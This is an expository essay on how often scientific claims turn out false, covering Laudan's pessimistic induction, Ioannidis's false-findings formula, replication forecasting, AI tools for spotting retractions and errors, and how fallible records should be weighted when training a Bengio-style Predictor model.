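The ether is probably the strongest example on Laudan's list. Nineteenth-century physicists had good evidence that light is a wave, and every other wave they knew travelled through something, as sound travels through air. Because light reaches us from the stars, they concluded that an invisible substance, the ether, fills all of space.

Fresnel's theory of waves in the ether was very successful. It implied that the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot in the middle, because waves from all around the edge arrive there in step. Siméon Poisson, who rejected the theory, thought this consequence was absurd, but an experiment showed the spot. Fresnel also worked out how much light a surface reflects. For light that hits the surface straight on, the reflected share is

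$$R = \left(\frac{n_1 - n_2}{n_1 + n_2}\right)^2,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ measure how much each material slows light down. They are about 1 for air and 1.5 for ordinary glass, so the surface reflects 4% of the light.

Laudan recalls that James Clerk Maxwell, the leading theoretical physicist of the next generation, considered the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in science. Maxwell showed that light is an electromagnetic wave but still thought it needed an ether. Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, did not need an ether. Fresnel's formula also follows from Maxwell's equations, so physicists still use it.

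| What a curator might have recorded in 1850 | Verdict today |
|---|---|
| The shadow of a small disc has a bright spot in the middle | True |
| A glass surface reflects about 4% of the light that hits it straight on | True |
| Light is a wave | Incomplete, because light also behaves like particles |
| Light is a vibration of the ether | False |

In 1900 the mathematician Henri Poincaré used Fresnel's equations to answer critics who called science bankrupt because its theories never lasted. He argued that the equations survive because they describe real relations between things, even when scientists are wrong about what the things are. Some modern realists claim more broadly that scientists keep the parts of a theory that produced its successes and drop the rest. They say the caloric theory fits this pattern, because its correct predictions didn't require heat to be a substance.

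Laudan objects that a great deal is lost when one theory replaces another. Physicists made detailed claims about the ether's density and how it compresses. No later theory could keep those claims even as approximations, because the ether doesn't exist and so its density has no correct value.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford raises a different objection, that realists rely on hindsight. They use current theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its successes, so it's no surprise that the answers match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that scientists can, without relying on a later theory, identify the parts that produced the successes. Newton's law of gravity explained 531 arc-seconds per century of the slow turning of Mercury's orbit. Einstein accepted this success before he had a replacement for Newton's theory, and insisted that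 the replacement reproduce Newton's law as an approximation.

Even if this reply is right, hindsight is still a problem for a curator, who has to choose what to record before the replacement theory arrives. Maxwell couldn't tell that the ether was the part to drop. The curator can partly solve this by recording only the weakest claim that yields the successful prediction. The formula for reflection doesn't involve an ether, so a careful curator in 1850 could have recorded the formula and left the ether out. However, a curator who applied this rule to everything might record little except mathematics.

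### Theories that nobody had thought of

In *Pyrrhic Victories* (2003), Kyle Stanford calls the pessimistic induction the most powerful challenge to realism. In 2006 he proposed a version about the limits of scientists' imagination. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, but this only works if the true theory is among those they considered. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theory that later won, even though the evidence they already had supported it equally well. He concludes that today's scientists are probably also overlooking such theories, which philosophers call *unconceived alternatives*.

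The history of light illustrates the problem. In the early nineteenth century, physicists were choosing between the theory that light is made of particles and the theory that it is a wave in an ether. Evidence against particles seemed to support the ether because physicists were not considering a wave that needs no medium.

The main reply to Stanford's argument is that an unconceived theory may not be very different from the current one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a new theory would do little damage if it kept most of what we now believe. So the argument still depends on how much survives when theories change. It does show that a predictor should reserve some probability for theories nobody has written down, since the right one may be among them.

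### Counting theories

Laudan picked theories that had failed, so his list can't show how common failure is. Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, drew a random sample instead. He searched an Oxford dictionary of physics, another of chemistry and a companion to the history of science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". He found 1,046 entries and sampled 40. He judged that scientists still accept 32 of them (80%), have abandoned 3 (7.5%) and are still debating 5 (12.5%). An earlier sample of 40 theories gave similar results, with 15% abandoned.

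Random selection removes Laudan's bias, but the sample still favors surviving theories. Dictionaries of physics and chemistry mostly explain ideas that people still use, so many abandoned theories could not be sampled. Mizrahi notes that these books do cover some discarded ideas, including phlogiston and caloric. But a chemist who had drawn the same kind of sample in 1770 would have counted phlogiston as accepted. The 80% figure describes what scientists believe now about entries in recent books, with no follow-up to see whether those beliefs last. A better test would sample theories from textbooks of, say, 1880 and check how many are still accepted.

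The classification is also debatable. Mizrahi puts "jumping genes" among the five debated entries, although biologists have accepted for decades that some pieces of DNA move around the genome.

Fahrbach (2009), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, attacks the second premise, that today's theories don't differ in any important way from past ones. He argues that at least 80% of all scientific work has been done since 1950, and that practically all of the most successful theories have been stable during that time. His examples include evolution, the atomic theory of matter and the role of bacteria and viruses in infectious disease. Scientists had abandoned all the theories on Laudan's list by more than a century ago, when they had done only about 5% of the work done to date. Fahrbach's claim about growth is well supported. Baker and Powell (2024), in *Scientists around the world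 report millions of new discoveries every year*, write that the number of published articles has doubled every 10 to 15 years since 1900.

The philosopher Brad Wray replies that earlier scientists could have made the same argument. If the total amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, then at any date the share done in the previous 60 years is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{60/20} = 87.5\%.$$

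A physicist in 1890 could have dismissed all failures before 1830 as a small and unrepresentative part of science and concluded that the ether theory would survive.

Wray's reply goes too far if it means that all periods are alike. General relativity has far better evidence behind it than the crystal spheres that ancient astronomers thought carried the planets, so it should be less likely to be refuted. Fahrbach similarly argues in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence* that each of today's best theories has had far more predictive success than any refuted theory did.

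Better evidence is a good reason to expect fewer failures, but it's hard to say how many fewer. Newton's theory of gravity was also far more successful than anything before it, and it stood for more than 200 years before Einstein replaced it. The period of stability since 1950 is short by comparison. Fahrbach says that fundamental physics "needs special treatment", so his optimism applies mainly to the rest of science.

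### The missing base rate

Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, argue that neither side can reach its conclusion without knowing the base rate, the share of all candidate theories that are true. They compare success to a medical test. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive, but only one of them will be ill. Similarly, if true theories are rare enough, most successful theories could be false even if success is a good test of truth.

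The pessimistic induction has the same gap. Suppose Laudan's six-to-one ratio was correct and all true theories succeed. At least two very different histories could have produced that ratio.

| Past candidate theories that were true | Chance that a false theory succeeds | Successful past theories that were true | Successful theories true today, if half of all candidates are true |
|---|---|---|---|
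| 1 in 121 | 5% | 1 in 7 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1 in 7 | 60% |

In the first row, success is an excellent test, and past scientists had very few true theories to choose from. In the second row, success is a poor test. We can't tell from Laudan's ratio which row is right, and the assumption that half of today's candidates are true is only for illustration, since nobody knows the real share. It isn't clear how to count theories, because Newtonian mechanics alone came in many versions, and anyone who already knew which theories were true wouldn't need to infer it from their success.

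Realists have several replies. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) points out that realists only defend well-established theories, so the share of all theories that are true is irrelevant. Henderson (2017) objects in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy* that the medical comparison assumes random sampling, which doesn't apply to theories. Both have a point, because scientists don't pick theories at random. But we can't calculate how many of the selected theories are true unless we know how strongly scientists' selection favours true ones.

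A more promising reply starts from something observable, the share of tested theories in a field that succeed. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed it in 2018, and Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, defends it against later criticism. Let $P(S)$ be the share of theories that succeed, $P(T)$ the share that are approximately true, and $k$ the highest plausible chance that a false theory succeeds. Every successful theory is either true or a false one that got through, so

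$$P(S) \le P(T) + k, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad P(T) \ge P(S) - k.$$

If 40% of the theories in a field succeed and $k$ is 5%, at least 35% of all the theories are true. At most 65% are false, and at most 5% of those succeed, so successful false theories make up at most 3.25% of the total. At least about 92% of the successful theories are therefore true.

This calculation supplies a base rate only if one already accepts that false theories rarely succeed. Laudan's examples are meant to cast doubt on that premise. If $k$ were 67%, the formula would give no minimum. The calculation also assumes that a new theory is about as likely to succeed as earlier ones in its field.

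Magnus and Callender recommend giving up such general arguments and looking at the evidence for each claim. Physicists settled the dispute about atoms this way, rather than by arguing that atoms must exist because most successful theories are true. Max Planck, once a forceful opponent of atomic theory, changed his mind because of theory and experiments about atoms, such as Jean Perrin's work on the random motion of tiny particles in liquid.

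### Near-unanimous agreement

A curator can't examine the evidence for every claim separately. *Second level evidence for future-proof science* notes that the evidence for a single claim can be too vast, and involve too many disciplines, for any one scientist to master.

Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, suggests judging whether a claim is *future-proof* only by how far scientists agree on it. A claim qualifies if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. He says no claim that met these conditions has ever been overturned. This is a better filter than acceptance by 99.9% of the public, because the people who must agree are those best able to find a mistake.

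The criterion seems to exclude many famous errors. Vickers, in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, gives three examples of overturned views: that the Sun goes round the Earth, that the shape of a skull reveals a person's mental strengths, and that continents don't drift. Ptolemy's contemporaries didn't form a large, international scientific community. The geologists who rejected continental drift are a harder case, because there were many of them in many countries. But Arthur Holmes in Britain and Alexander du Toit in South Africa argued for drift, so it's doubtful that 95% of geologists would have called fixed continents a fact. The unit distance conjecture wouldn't have met the criterion either, since the mathematicians who believed it knew that nobody had proved it.

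The ether is a harder case for Vickers. Nobody surveyed physicists about it in 1880, but a large majority might well have called it a fact. He could reply that the physicists of the time were too few or too similar. That may be true, but if people decide whether a community was diverse enough only after learning that it was wrong, no past error could ever count against the criterion.

To interpret "never overturned", we also have to know how many claims were checked and how long each has had to fail. Large and diverse scientific communities mostly arose in the twentieth century, so many claims that pass have had less than a hundred years to fail. Even if a historian found 100 independent claims that passed and none had failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

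Carnegie Mellon University's *Networks of Concepts Demonstrate How Scientific Knowledge Grows* describes another sign of stability. Researchers mapped the connections between concepts in different fields and found that core concepts, such as vaccination, change less as a field develops. But this measures how scientists use concepts, not whether their claims are true, so the ether would probably have looked like a core concept of nineteenth-century optics.

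### The Earth's orbit and the contents of the universe

The claim that the Earth orbits the Sun has survived several changes of theory. Copernicus built the planets' paths from circles, and Kepler replaced them with ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses by a force, and Einstein replaced the force with the curvature of space and time. In all these theories the Earth goes round the Sun once a year. But Copernicus also believed that the Sun was near the centre of the universe, and a curator who recorded that as fact would have been wrong.

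A future theory of gravity is very unlikely to overturn the claim that the Earth orbits the Sun, because it would have to explain the same observations. Nearby stars appear to shift back and forth over the year as the Earth moves, and engineers use the planets' orbits to steer spacecraft. Physicists can still make the claim more precise by saying that the Earth and the Sun both move around their common centre of mass, which lies inside the Sun.

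Some claims about invisible things are almost as secure. Scientists still accept that atoms exist, even though they have rejected John Dalton's belief that atoms are indivisible and Bohr's description of their electrons. Many independent kinds of experiment now detect atoms. The claim that atoms exist is therefore much more secure than any particular account of what they ultimately are.

Claims about what fundamentally exists are the least secure, even if we set aside the pessimistic induction. Magnus and Callender point out that general relativity and quantum theory contradict each other. In general relativity the geometry of space and time changes in response to matter, while in quantum theory it is fixed. Both theories make extremely accurate predictions, but they can't both be exactly true. A curator could safely record that general relativity correctly predicts the turning of Mercury's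 orbit, but should keep "gravity is the curvature of space and time" as a hypothesis whose probability the model estimates.

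## What separates stable findings from unstable ones

Geneticists have produced some of the least reliable findings in science and some of the most reliable, often about the same diseases. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) cite a survey of early reports linking gene variants to common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently. Most associations from later genome-wide studies held up. The reasons for this contrast also explain much of the differences in reliability between other fields, but only where the fields' failure rates measure similar things.

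### Which failure rates are comparable

| Claims | How researchers chose them | Failures | What counted as a failure | Time to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics measurements | All pairs of results for 864 quantities | 16% of 53,988 pairs (weighted) | Results more than 2 combined uncertainties apart | Varies by pair |
| Mathematical papers | All papers on arXiv | About 2,600 of several hundred thousand (0.3–1.3%) | Withdrawal for any reason | Days to decades |
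| Established medical practices | Tested in a trial in one of three leading journals | 396 of 1,644 (24%) | No better than an older or lesser alternative | Unknown |
| Claims that a treatment works | Over 1,000 citations and a comparable later study | 7 of 34 (21%) | Later research contradicted the claim | Up to 15 years |
| Trials picked for family doctors | Screened for quality and relevance | 35 of 408 (9%) | Later evidence reversed the result | 12–17 years |
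| Conclusions about liver disease | Articles from 1945–1999, mostly in two journals | 190 of 474 (40%) | Specialists judged them false or obsolete | 10–64 years |
| Effects in cancer biology | Main experiments of famous papers | 55 of 97 (57%) | New result not significant in the same direction | One retest |
| Brazilian laboratory experiments | Random sample for three methods | 36 of 45 (80%) | New result not significant in the same direction | One retest |
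| Social science papers | Random sample, then whatever was feasible | 83.2 of 164 (51%) | New result not significant in the same pattern | One retest |
| Early gene–disease links | Studied at least three times | 160 of 166 (96%) | Did not replicate consistently | Unknown |
| Genome-wide associations | All significant variants for nine traits | 946 of 6,289 (15%) | Missed the threshold of 5 in 100 million, or changed direction | One retest |
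| Articles in all fields | Published 2000–2024 | 49,000 of 42 million (0.12%) | Retraction | 1–25 years |
| Scientific theories | Random entries in recent reference books | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | Scientists have abandoned the theory | None |

The rates for cancer biology, Brazilian laboratories and the social sciences are the easiest to compare, because all three projects repeated positive findings once and defined failure in nearly the same way. But they chose their findings differently. SCORE, for example, started with 1,500 eligible papers, but Tyner and colleagues completed replications for only 164, a selection that depended on cost and on who was willing to do the work. The three rates are good evidence that about half or more of such findings fail a retest, but weak evidence about which field is worst.

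Genome-wide associations failed less often than the laboratory findings even though the test for them was much stricter, so the different criteria don't explain the better record in genetics.

The yearly rates of false conclusions over the first two decades are about the same for family doctors' trials and liver disease, although the rates listed are 9% and 40%. The retraction and withdrawal rows count decisions about papers, and the physics row counts pairs of measurements, so none of these can be compared with the other rows.

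These figures don't give a meaningful failure rate for science as a whole. Dividing all the failures by all the claims gives about 0.1%, because the 42 million articles in the retraction row far outnumber the claims in the other rows. Averaging the 13 percentages gives about 32%, but that would change if we dropped one laboratory project or added another branch of medicine. Berna Devezer and Erkan Buzbas object even to averages within a single project like SCORE. According to Rubin's *Critical Metascience Roundup*, they argue that an average over very different kinds of research has no stable scientific interpretation.

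### The share of positive findings that are true

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a formula that explains much of the pattern among statistical findings. It concerns positive findings, meaning relationships that pass a test of statistical significance, and has three inputs:

- $R$ is the number of real relationships for every nonexistent one, among all those that researchers in a field test.
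- $\alpha$ is the significance threshold, which is the chance that a test of a nonexistent relationship comes out positive.
- $\beta$ is the chance that a test misses a real relationship, so $1-\beta$ is the power.

For every nonexistent relationship they test, researchers also test $R$ real ones. They detect $(1-\beta)R$ of the real ones and get $\alpha$ false alarms, so the share of positive findings that are true is

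$$\frac{(1-\beta)R}{R-\beta R+\alpha}.$$

The table shows the results of three searches that each include 1,000 real relationships.

| Search | $R$ | Power | Threshold | Real relationships found | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary experiments | 1 to 10 | 80% | 5% | 800 | 500 | 62% |
| Candidate genes | 1 to 1,000 | 20% | 5% | 200 | 50,000 | 0.4% |
| Whole genome | 1 to 100,000 | 80% | 5 in 100 million | 800 | 5 | 99% |

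The genome-wide search starts with odds a hundred times worse than the candidate-gene search, but its findings are far more reliable. Its strict threshold removes nearly all the false alarms, and its samples are large enough for real effects to pass that threshold.

Pauker (2005) points out in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* that the formula is simpler in terms of odds. A positive result multiplies the odds that a relationship is real by $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, which is 16 for the ordinary experiments, 4 for the candidate genes and 16 million for the whole genome.

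Pauker's version also shows how much a successful replication raises the probability that a finding is true. If a second, independent experiment with the same power and threshold is also positive, the odds for an ordinary finding rise by another factor of 16, and the share true rises from 62% to 96%. For a candidate gene, the share rises only from 0.4% to 1.6%. The label "replicated" is therefore much more reliable in some fields than in others, so a curator can't require the same number of replications in every field.

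When most of the relationships tested don't exist, positive findings are less reliable and negative ones are more reliable. This is the case in the ordinary experiments, where about 98% of the negative results are correct. It also fits the records in liver disease and cancer biology, where findings of no effect held up better than positive ones.

### Bias and crowded fields

The basic formula assumes that only chance produces false alarms. Ioannidis adds a term for bias, $u$, which is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway. They might drop inconvenient patients, for example, or change the definition of the disease. The share true becomes

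$$\frac{(1-\beta)R+u\beta R}{R+\alpha-\beta R+u-u\alpha+u\beta R}.$$

When $u$ is 10%, the share of findings that are true falls from 62% to 36% in the ordinary experiments. The genome-wide search is far more sensitive to bias because it tests so many relationships that don't exist. If bias turned one in a million of its negative results into a reported association, the share that are true would fall from 99% to 88%, and at one in a thousand it would be below 1%. A strict threshold therefore works only with the corrections that geneticists make for ancestry and other systematic errors.

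Competition can have a similar effect. Suppose ten teams independently test the same ordinary hypotheses, and people hear about a relationship as soon as one team gets a positive result. Only about 20% of the relationships people hear about would be real, even if every team is honest. Ioannidis suggests that this is why findings in fashionable fields so often cause excitement and then disappointment. Competition may also have contributed to the thousands of citations for the serotonin gene finding.

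These inputs match several rows of the cross-field table. Cancer biologists typically used samples of eight, which gives low power unless the effect is huge. Early gene studies combined small samples with poor odds and flexible analyses. The trials picked for family doctors tested treatments that had usually shown promise already, so their odds were better. The formula describes choosing among many possible relationships, so it doesn't apply to the speed of light, a proof or the ether, where the errors came from shared assumptions and faulty reasoning.

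### The dispute over the inputs

Nobody can observe $R$ or $u$ directly, so people who accept the formula can still disagree about how much published research is false. Allowing for some bias, Ioannidis estimates that a positive result is true about 85% of the time if it comes from a large, well-run randomised trial of a treatment with an even chance of working. The figure is about one in four for small early trials and about 0.1% for searches through thousands of genes at the usual significance threshold. Most published findings are therefore false only if the weaker kinds of research dominate the literature.

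Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that more claims are false than many people suspect, but call the proof partly circular. They object that the model weakens all evidence so much that even a meta-analysis can't be convincing. Because of the model's bias term, $u$, even a study with no false alarms from chance and no missed effects can't raise the share of claims that are true above $R/(R+u)$, where $R$ is the prior odds that a claim is true. That limit is 50% if both are 0.1, so assuming that much bias nearly assumes the conclusion.

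In his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, Ioannidis (2007) denied claiming that no evidence could be convincing, and said that large trials are a minority of the literature. The disagreement is partly about whether bias stays the same as studies improve. If researchers publish their plan before they see the data, bias ($u$) should fall, which would raise the limit.

Jager and Leek (2013), in *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true*, tried to replace the assumptions with data. They searched the abstracts of all 77,430 papers that four leading medical journals and one epidemiology journal published from 2000 to 2010, and found *p*-values in 5,322. A *p*-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real relationship. When there is no real relationship, *p*-values are spread evenly, so as many fall between 0.04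 and 0.05 as between 0 and 0.01. When there is one, most *p*-values are very small. Jager and Leek worked out which mixture of these two patterns best fitted the significant *p*-values, and estimated that 14% of the positive results were false. The estimates for individual journals ranged from 11% to 19%.

With this method, selective reporting can make false findings look real. If researchers try 20 analyses of a nonexistent relationship and report only the lowest *p*-value, it will often be small enough to look like a sign of a real effect. Also, only 7% of the abstracts contained a *p*-value, and those abstracts may not be typical.

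*Different methods* (2021), a comment in the journal of the Norwegian Medical Association, calls Jager and Leek's estimate of 14% far too low. It points out that five of six very highly cited cohort studies turned out to be false positives. But it counts greatly exaggerated effects as false, whereas Jager and Leek count only effects that don't exist. Six famous studies are also a poor sample of the research in the five journals Jager and Leek examined.

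Ulrich Schimmack and František Bartoš tried to correct for selective publication in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* (2023). They used an upper limit on the share of significant results that are false. The limit depends on the percentage of all tests, published or not, that are significant. If 30% of tests are significant at the 5% threshold, at most about 12% of the significant results can be false. The percentage of tests that are significant is hard to estimate when negative results go unpublished.

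Replication Index's *Why Most Published Clinical Trials Are Not False*, a blog post written with ChatGPT, reports that their estimate agreed with Jager and Leek's. It also wrongly presents the upper limit as following from 30% power. With 30% power and odds of 1 to 10, Ioannidis's formula implies that 62.5% of positive findings are false.

The two papers disagree less about large clinical trials than their titles suggest. Ioannidis estimates that 85% of these findings are true, so 15% are false, close to Jager and Leek's 14%. They disagree much more about observational research. Ioannidis expects most of its findings to be false, while Jager and Leek estimated that only 11% were false in the epidemiology journal.

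*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines a further objection, that the formula treats every hypothesis as either true or false. If many real effects are tiny, a finding can count as true even though the published effect is ten times too large. A curator therefore can't use Ioannidis's formula or the 14% estimate to judge how often published effect sizes are right.

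### Forecasting which findings will replicate

The formula applies to whole groups of findings. A curator would also like to know which findings will fail, without paying to replicate each one. Researchers first used prediction markets to test whether their colleagues could predict this. People in these markets trade a contract that pays out only if a study replicates, so its price serves as an estimate of the probability of replication. In four early projects with 103 replications, market prices correctly predicted 73% of the outcomes and surveys of researchers 66%, according to *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences*. On average, the researchers overestimated the chance of replication by about 10 percentage points.

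Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues report a similar bias for classic psychology findings in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (2026). Traders in 2019 and 2020 expected 70% of the findings to replicate, but only 16 of 28 (57%) did. Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.43 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69), so they contained some information but possibly very little.

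SCORE collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers. One team ran markets and surveys with prizes, and the other, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each claim before giving estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compared the forecasts with 37 replications. The markets correctly predicted about 73% of the results and the discussion groups about 68%. Zimmer reports that the experts were right about three-quarters of the time across 132 replications. The Center for Open Science gives slightly higher figures, 78% for the markets and 76% for the groups, but these use whichever measure suited each method best.

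Early computer models seemed to predict replication about as well as people. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019) describes a model that used simple features, such as sample size and effect size, to correctly predict 71% of a new set of replications. SCORE's three AI systems did much worse. According to *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, their scores somewhat resembled human judgments but didn't separate the claims that replicated from those that failed.

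The Center for Open Science then held a three-round public competition in which teams estimated each claim's probability of replicating. It graded them by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated, top-rated fifth | Replicated, bottom-rated fifth |
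|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points more than the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

These results are somewhat inflated because they come from each team's best model, chosen after the outcomes were known. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the median accuracy rose from 51% in the first round to 63% in the second. The third round, in 2026, used claims about health behaviour instead of SCORE's claims, and the models were overconfident when they gave high probabilities. With only 41 claims, some of the decline could be due to chance.

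### Ranking claims and judging a single claim

A model can usefully rank claims even if nobody should trust its prediction for any single one. In the third round, 46% of the claims replicated. Keeping only the top-rated fifth would have raised this to 61%, but 39% of the claims kept would still have failed. Dropping only the bottom-rated fifth would have raised the rate to about 50%. The ranking would be more useful for deciding which claims to retest first than for filtering them.

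Only much better forecasts would remove this problem. The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on them in practice. A perfectly calibrated model could score 0.20 by giving every claim a probability of either 72% or 28%, but a curator who labelled all the 72% claims as true would mislabel 28% of them. It would be more sensible to store the probability than to turn it into a true-or-false label.

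### Language models and retracted papers

Recognising a retracted paper should be easier than predicting a replication, because retractions are public. In 2025, Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT 30 times to evaluate each of 217 articles that had been retracted or had drawn serious concerns. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retraction or the concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. ChatGPT rated some of the retracted papers as high quality.

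Chatbots did badly even when researchers asked them directly about retractions. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications, 50 of them retracted papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly listed almost 18% of Boldt's intact papers as retracted. They made the same mistake with about 4.5% of papers by other researchers named Boldt, which suggests that they were partly relying on the author's reputation.

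Open models without internet access performed no better in April 2026. Given the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles, three models misclassified them as not retracted in 82%, 84% and 88% of cases. The opposite mistake was rare, with 55 false claims of retraction for 34,070 intact articles (0.2%). Without a way to look up retractions, a model depends on its training text, and many retractions happen after that text was written. Curators can avoid this problem entirely by looking papers up in a database instead of relying on a model.

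### Finding errors in papers

AI systems have become much better at finding errors by reading a paper. In 2025, the best model that Son and colleagues tested found about a fifth of the known errors in their collection. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 29 of those errors, all in equations or proofs. A single request to a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16 of them (55%). Google's tool, which divides a paper into sections and spends more computation on the difficult ones, found 26 (90%). To count as correct, a description of an error did not have to match the official one as closely as in 2025, but a person checked every grade.

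Google's test didn't measure false alarms. In a survey of about 860 computer scientists who had used earlier versions of the tool, only 56% at one conference and 65% at another said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

Other researchers plant errors in recent papers so they know what a system should find. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers and tested 12 systems. The best system found 125 of 177 errors in astrophysics (71%), and another found 146 of 180 in machine learning (81%). Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. In astrophysics, misrepresented citations were the hardest errors to catch. Even a system that retrieved and read the cited papers found only 47% of them.

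Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, but together they found 93, so a curator should use several. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system asked about it. This is a serious gap, because unreported measures are one of the main sources of the bias in Ioannidis's formula. (Both tests used models that newer ones have since replaced, so today's systems may do better.)

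Planted errors may differ from the ones researchers make, so Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers. It flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of the papers, depending on where they were published. "Substantive" included anything that could confuse a typical reader, so a much smaller share of the papers' main claims may be false. The researchers examined 316 of the reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 263 (83%). In a separate test with planted errors, the checker found only 60% of them.

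AI models can reanalyse a study's data as well as read its text. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) tested a language model on a sample of 180 studies. The model reached the original conclusion in 80% of the studies it could assess, but recovered the original effect size within a narrow margin in only 24%.

A checker of this kind could remove many wrong formulas, miscopied numbers and faulty analyses from a training set. It would do much less about the 500 false alarms among the ordinary experiments, because those researchers made no mistake that a reader could find. Their data happened to show a relationship that doesn't exist, and detecting that usually takes new data.

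## What false facts do to a model trained on them

Even a curator with good checking tools will let some false records through. The harm they do depends largely on whether the training procedure allows for them. The mathematics of the Scientist AI doesn't, because Bengio and colleagues assume that "only true things are observed", although they expect contextualization to make a few errors.

### A false record treated as certain

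Training pushes the Predictor towards a *posterior*, which is the probability of each hypothesis in light of the evidence. For a hypothesis $H$ and a set of records $D$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(H)\,P(D \mid H)}{P(D)}.$$

Here $P(H)$ is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, $P(D \mid H)$ is the probability of the records if the hypothesis is true, and $P(D)$ is their average probability over all hypotheses. If a record counts as certainly true, any hypothesis that contradicts it has $P(D \mid H) = 0$, so its posterior probability is zero. Later evidence can't raise that probability, because each update only multiplies it by another number.

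For example, a curator in 1935 might have recorded as fact that the speed of light is between 299,768 and 299,780 km/s. A model trained to treat this as certain would have given the true value, about 299,792 km/s, a probability of zero. When measurements close to the true value arrived in the 1940s, the model would have had to explain them some other way, perhaps by wrongly inferring that all the new instruments shared a fault.

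Adding the correct interval as a second fact would make things worse, because no hypothesis fits both intervals. $P(D)$ would then also be zero, and Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. The two contradictory theorems about ∞-groupoids would have the same effect. Bengio and colleagues require the prior to give every causal model some probability, so no theory is excluded at the start, but a single false record can still exclude the right one.

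In practice, the Predictor's outputs stay strictly between 0 and 1, because exact zeros would disrupt training. Bengio and colleagues call this a convention, and the target can be 0 or 1. A real model would therefore give the true speed of light a tiny probability that further training pushes closer to zero.

They recommend abstaining more often, but that helps only when the model is unsure, and a false record makes it confident. Their definition of overconfidence also misses this problem, because it covers only answers where the Predictor is much more certain than the ideal posterior, and a false record can make the ideal posterior certain too. The Predictor also estimates how likely it is that releasing an answer would cause harm, and a false record that some compound is harmless could lower those estimates.

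### Giving each record a chance of being wrong

The repair is to treat every record as fallible. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a record is wrong, whichever hypothesis holds. If a claim is true, a record will say so with probability $1-\varepsilon$. If the claim is false, a record will still say it is true with probability $\varepsilon$. One record can therefore multiply the odds of the claim by at most

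$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is 2%, this factor is 49. A claim with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 rises to odds of 49 to 1,000, a probability of about 4.7%. If the record had counted as certain, the probability would have risen to 100%.

The repair also makes mistakes reversible. A false record divides the odds of the true hypothesis by 49, and one independent correct record restores them.

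The probability of a claim depends heavily on whether the records supporting it are independent. The table shows this probability for the same unlikely claim when every record supports it and each has a 2% chance of being wrong.

| Supporting records | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 2 with independent errors | 71% |
| 3 with independent errors | 99.2% |
| 10 with one shared source of error | 4.7% |
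| 10 with a tenth of the error shared | 29% |

Ten records that share one source of error count as one record, because they are either all correct or all wrong. For example, two chemical databases listed 885 results under the wrong protein because of a single confused abbreviation.

In the last row, there is a 0.2% chance that one fault makes all ten records wrong, and the rest of the error is independent. Even this small overlap keeps the probability that the claim is true below one in three. Adding more records that agree helps only up to a point. If 400 such records all agreed, that would count against the claim, because independent errors should have made a few of them disagree. Raymond Birge noticed too late that measurements of the speed of light had agreed suspiciously well.

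A field's published failure rate depends on the prior odds as well as on $\varepsilon$, as in Ioannidis's formula, so it would be a mistake to use that rate as $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 2% and the prior odds are 1 to 10, about 17% of the claims recorded as true are false. A curator has to calculate $\varepsilon$ from the failure rate and the prior odds, and the prior odds are usually a guess.

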